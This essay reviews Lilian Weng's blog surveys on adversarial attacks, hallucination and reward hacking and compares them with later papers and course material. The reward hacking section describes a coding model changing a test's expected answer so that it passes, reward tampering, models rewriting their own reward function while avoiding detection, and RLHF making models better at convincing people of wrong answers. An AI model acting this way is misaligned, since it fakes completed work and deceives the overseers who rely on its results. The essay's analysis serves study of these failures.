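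*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models (LLMs)*, another introductory page, borrows less. It credits Lil'Log for a diagram of threats that Weng had taken, with credit, from Greshake and colleagues. It classifies attacks differently from Weng and includes the corruption of training data, which she had left out. Weng's post also has a full Chinese translation, last updated in December 2024, with the figures and reference list. Unlike the English reposts, the translation suggests a real Chinese-language readership.

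The formula also shows where the 2023 post is out of date and what a reader who relied on it would miss. For an image classifier, *S* can be the set of changes too slight for a person to see, but a chatbot's attacker can type anything. By 2025 security researchers were pointing out that without such a limit it is hard to specify what an attacker can do, and therefore hard to compare defences. They were also considering attackers who, unlike Weng's, can alter the model itself, and giving more attention to agents that act through tools.

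### Hallucination

People had come to call almost any mistake by a language model a hallucination. "Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs" (Weng, 2024) narrows the word to fabricated output that neither the supplied text nor world knowledge supports. It distinguishes in-context hallucinations, which conflict with the source text given to the model, from extrinsic ones, which have no grounding in the training data. Since nobody can search all the training data for every answer, Weng treats the data as a stand-in for world knowledge and asks whether outside sources can verify the output. She adds that a model should say so when it doesn't know.

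*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, includes examples that fit each type. In one, a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document, so in Weng's terms it is an in-context hallucination. In another, a user asks about a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and the model produces an extrinsic hallucination by praising its unique collections.

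Weng then sets in-context hallucination aside. She covers causes first, then detection and remedies, but skips methods that edit individual neurons. Among the causes, she focuses most on an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues on fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. They sorted questions by whether a model could already answer them, then trained it on a mixture of both kinds. The model learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly, and it did best after learning most of the familiar examples and only a few of the unfamiliar ones. Once it had learned most of the unfamiliar ones, it made more mistakes on other questions, so fine-tuning is a risky way to teach a model new facts.

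*HalluLens*, by Bang and colleagues, is a good test of whether researchers took their definitions from Weng. It appeared nine months after her post and, like the post, defines extrinsic hallucination by reference to the training data. But it credits the two types of hallucination to a survey by Ji and colleagues, and its reference list has no entry for Lil'Log. Weng's name appears there only as a co-author of OpenAI's report on GPT-4. *HalluLens* also calls the other type "intrinsic", as the survey did, where Weng writes "in-context". Ziwei Ji, the survey's first author, is the second author of *HalluLens*, so the team had little need of Weng's post to find the terms. Weng's post lists the same survey as its first reference.

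Newcomers could also learn a classification elsewhere. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) had divided the subject into factuality and faithfulness eight months before Weng's post. The three schemes differ mostly in their labels, except in how they treat out-of-date answers. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might be asked in December 2024 which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics, and answer Tokyo.

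| Answer | Weng | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Paris", against a document naming Mars | In-context hallucination | Faithfulness hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination |
| A description of an invented bookstore | Extrinsic hallucination | Factuality hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination |
| "Tokyo", which is out of date | Unclear | Factuality hallucination | A factual error, but no hallucination |

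The Tokyo answer agrees with the training data but is wrong about the outside world, and Weng's definition uses a check against the outside world as a substitute for a check against the training data. Bang and colleagues separate the two checks because the remedies differ. Giving the model a current document would correct the Tokyo answer, while the bookstore case requires the model to say that it has no information about the store. Weng covers both remedies, but a newcomer could easily conclude that they fix the same fault.

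Her reader would also miss how much less useful the second remedy can make a model. Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia, which they assumed was in every model's training data. For each hundred questions, the largest Llama 3.1 model declined about 57, got 12 wrong and got 32 right (the figures are rounded). GPT-4o declined 4, got 43 wrong and got 53 right. Both models are old now, but any count of hallucinations that ignores refusals will still make a model look better for declining to answer.

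Two other parts of the post need updating. Weng presents TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, as a way to measure whether models answer truthfully. Bang and colleagues checked Llama's results and found that the usual multiple-choice scoring had marked more than 200 potentially correct answers wrong, about a quarter of the test. Weng also blames pre-training errors on text that is out of date, missing or incorrect. Theoretical work has since shown that clean text would not be enough to prevent such errors. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model that has to guess one will usually pick one of the 364 wrong dates.

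### Reward hacking

"Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning" (Weng, 2024) is the most useful of the surveys for newcomers to AI safety. Weng defines reward hacking as exploiting flaws or ambiguities in the reward function to score highly without learning or completing the intended task. One of her examples is a coding model that changes the tests it has to pass.

Suppose a program should return the average of a list of numbers, and a test checks that 2 and 4 give 3. The program has a bug and returns their sum, 6. An honest model adds the missing division, while a reward hacker changes the test's expected answer to 6. Both changes earn the same reward if the reward function measures only whether the test passes, but only the first makes the program return the average.

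Weng divides reward hacking into two types: exploiting a badly specified goal or environment, and reward tampering, in which the model interferes with the mechanism that produces the reward. Editing the test looks like tampering, though Weng doesn't say which type it is. A model that left the test alone and wrote a program that returns 3 whenever it sees 2 and 4 would be exploiting a bad specification. She notes that some researchers treat tampering as a separate problem from reward hacking. Some introductory AI safety material does too, so a newcomer who started there would have learned a different classification from hers.

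She starts with the design of reward functions, including a result by Ng and colleagues from 1999 that helps to explain one of her later examples. A learner riding a simulated bicycle earns a reward for getting closer to a goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides from 10 metres away to 9, it gains 1 point. Riding back out costs nothing, so it can circle near the goal and collect a point each time round. Ng and colleagues studied extra rewards of this form:

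F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ gives each position a value, here minus its distance to the goal, and *s* and *s′* are the positions before and after a move. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ set to 1, moving from 10 metres to 9 earns −9 − (−10) = 1 and moving back earns −10 − (−9) = −1, so a full circle earns nothing in total. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a reward of this kind leaves the best strategy unchanged. Weng gives the theorem and the bicycle example in separate parts of the post without connecting them, which is a pity, because together they show a newcomer how a designer can close one loophole.

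Much of the rest of Weng's post on reward hacking was available elsewhere. She attributes the concept, a set of causes and ten possible remedies to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, and links to Krakovna and colleagues' list of specification gaming examples. *What is reward hacking?*, a question-and-answer page for newcomers, offered a similar definition before her post appeared. Both use the example of a boat in a racing game that scores points without finishing the race. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw jokes that every presentation on the subject must begin with that boat.

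Newcomers could not have learned the material on language models from the 2016 paper. Weng distinguishes between what people really want from a model, what human raters approve under time pressure, and the score from a reward model trained on those ratings. RLHF improves that score, but errors can enter at each step between it and what people really want. She reports an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. She also covers models that grade other models, and how reward hacking learned on one task tends to spread to others.

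The best evidence that teachers used this survey is *Reasoning & Reward Hacking* (2025), a lecture from a university course on trustworthy AI, which cites Weng's post twice in its references. One slide lists seven "types of reward hacking", each with a paper, and all seven papers are in Weng's reference list, so the selection very likely came from her. The slide's title is misleading, however, because Weng introduces such terms as related concepts and treats two of the seven, objective robustness and goal misgeneralization, as names for the same failure. A student could leave the lecture believing there are seven separate kinds of reward hacking.

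ElFadeel (2025), in *Mitigations for Reward Hacking*, repeats Weng's definition almost word for word, including the phrase "without genuinely learning or completing the intended task". He adds only that the reward function is a proxy. The shared subject alone is unlikely to explain so much common wording. *Reasoning & Reward Hacking*, however, also lists "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the specification gaming post by Krakovna and colleagues, so its lecturer had other sources for the basic ideas. A place on the reading list of a large introductory programme, such as BlueDot Impact or ARENA, would be stronger evidence of influence on newcomers than any of these cases.

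Writers on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, have not settled on a single definition of reward hacking. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward during training from gaming a task that a user has set. The two can occur together or separately. Weng's definition covers the first, but her examples go well beyond it, including models that drift from a user's intention while revising their own work, with no training involved, and even the 2008 financial crisis. Her post can't have made the term more precise, though it may have helped to popularize it.

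Weng admits that her section on remedies is thin, calls for more research and hopes to write a separate post on the subject. Her next post, in May 2025, was about models' thinking time instead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) now surveys remedies, grouping them by the cause they address: reducing human goals to a simple score, optimising that score too hard, or letting a model and its evaluator adapt to each other. In *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate*, another LessWrong discussion, a contributor urges researchers outside the laboratories to work on the narrower problem of getting a model to stop reward hacking when it knows it is doing so.

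*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also explains how these shortcuts can generalise into deception and manipulation of the systems meant to oversee a model. Weng had reported an early sign of this in an experiment by Denison and colleagues, where a model trained on increasingly serious kinds of cheating sometimes went on to rewrite its own reward function. It both did so and avoided detection in fewer than one in a thousand attempts.

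A reader who relied on Weng's post would miss how much models differ in their readiness to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. EleutherAI had more trouble than it expected getting models to hack through reinforcement learning. In its fine-tuning experiments, hacking generalized from one coding problem to another much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. Weng's general warning that more capable models find more loopholes is sound, but capability evidently explains only part of the difference between models.

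### Writing from inside OpenAI

Weng led safety work at OpenAI when she published the first two posts, and had left by the time of the third. Her position gave the attacks post some authority and let her make a few observations that an outsider might not have made. She mentions that OpenAI commonly had human experts attack its major models before release, including GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3. She also qualifies a well-known result by Zou and colleagues, who developed attacks on open models and found that they also worked on commercial ones. The open models were versions of Vicuna, which had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT. Weng points out that the attackers were therefore working with something close to a copy of their target. This is a useful caution that a newcomer would probably miss, and it also makes the result look a little less alarming for OpenAI.

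Weng's job may have influenced her choice of subjects. Jailbreaks, invented facts and cheating on tasks are problems a company must reduce before customers will trust its products, and Weng calls reward hacking a likely obstacle to deploying more autonomous systems. Someone who learned about AI safety only from these posts would hear little about who should decide what a model values, or how governments might misuse one.

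There is less reason to think she held back criticism. In the hallucination post she reports that RLHF, a method central to OpenAI's products, can make a model's confidence less reliable and its answers less factual. She also reprints false answers from GPT-3, including a conspiracy theory about the September 11 attacks. The attacks post has little on defences, and the reward hacking post has just as little on remedies. The shortage of published research is a simpler explanation for both than confidentiality. Confidentiality could explain the first, since she could hardly publish OpenAI's unreleased methods, but she wrote the second after she left the company.
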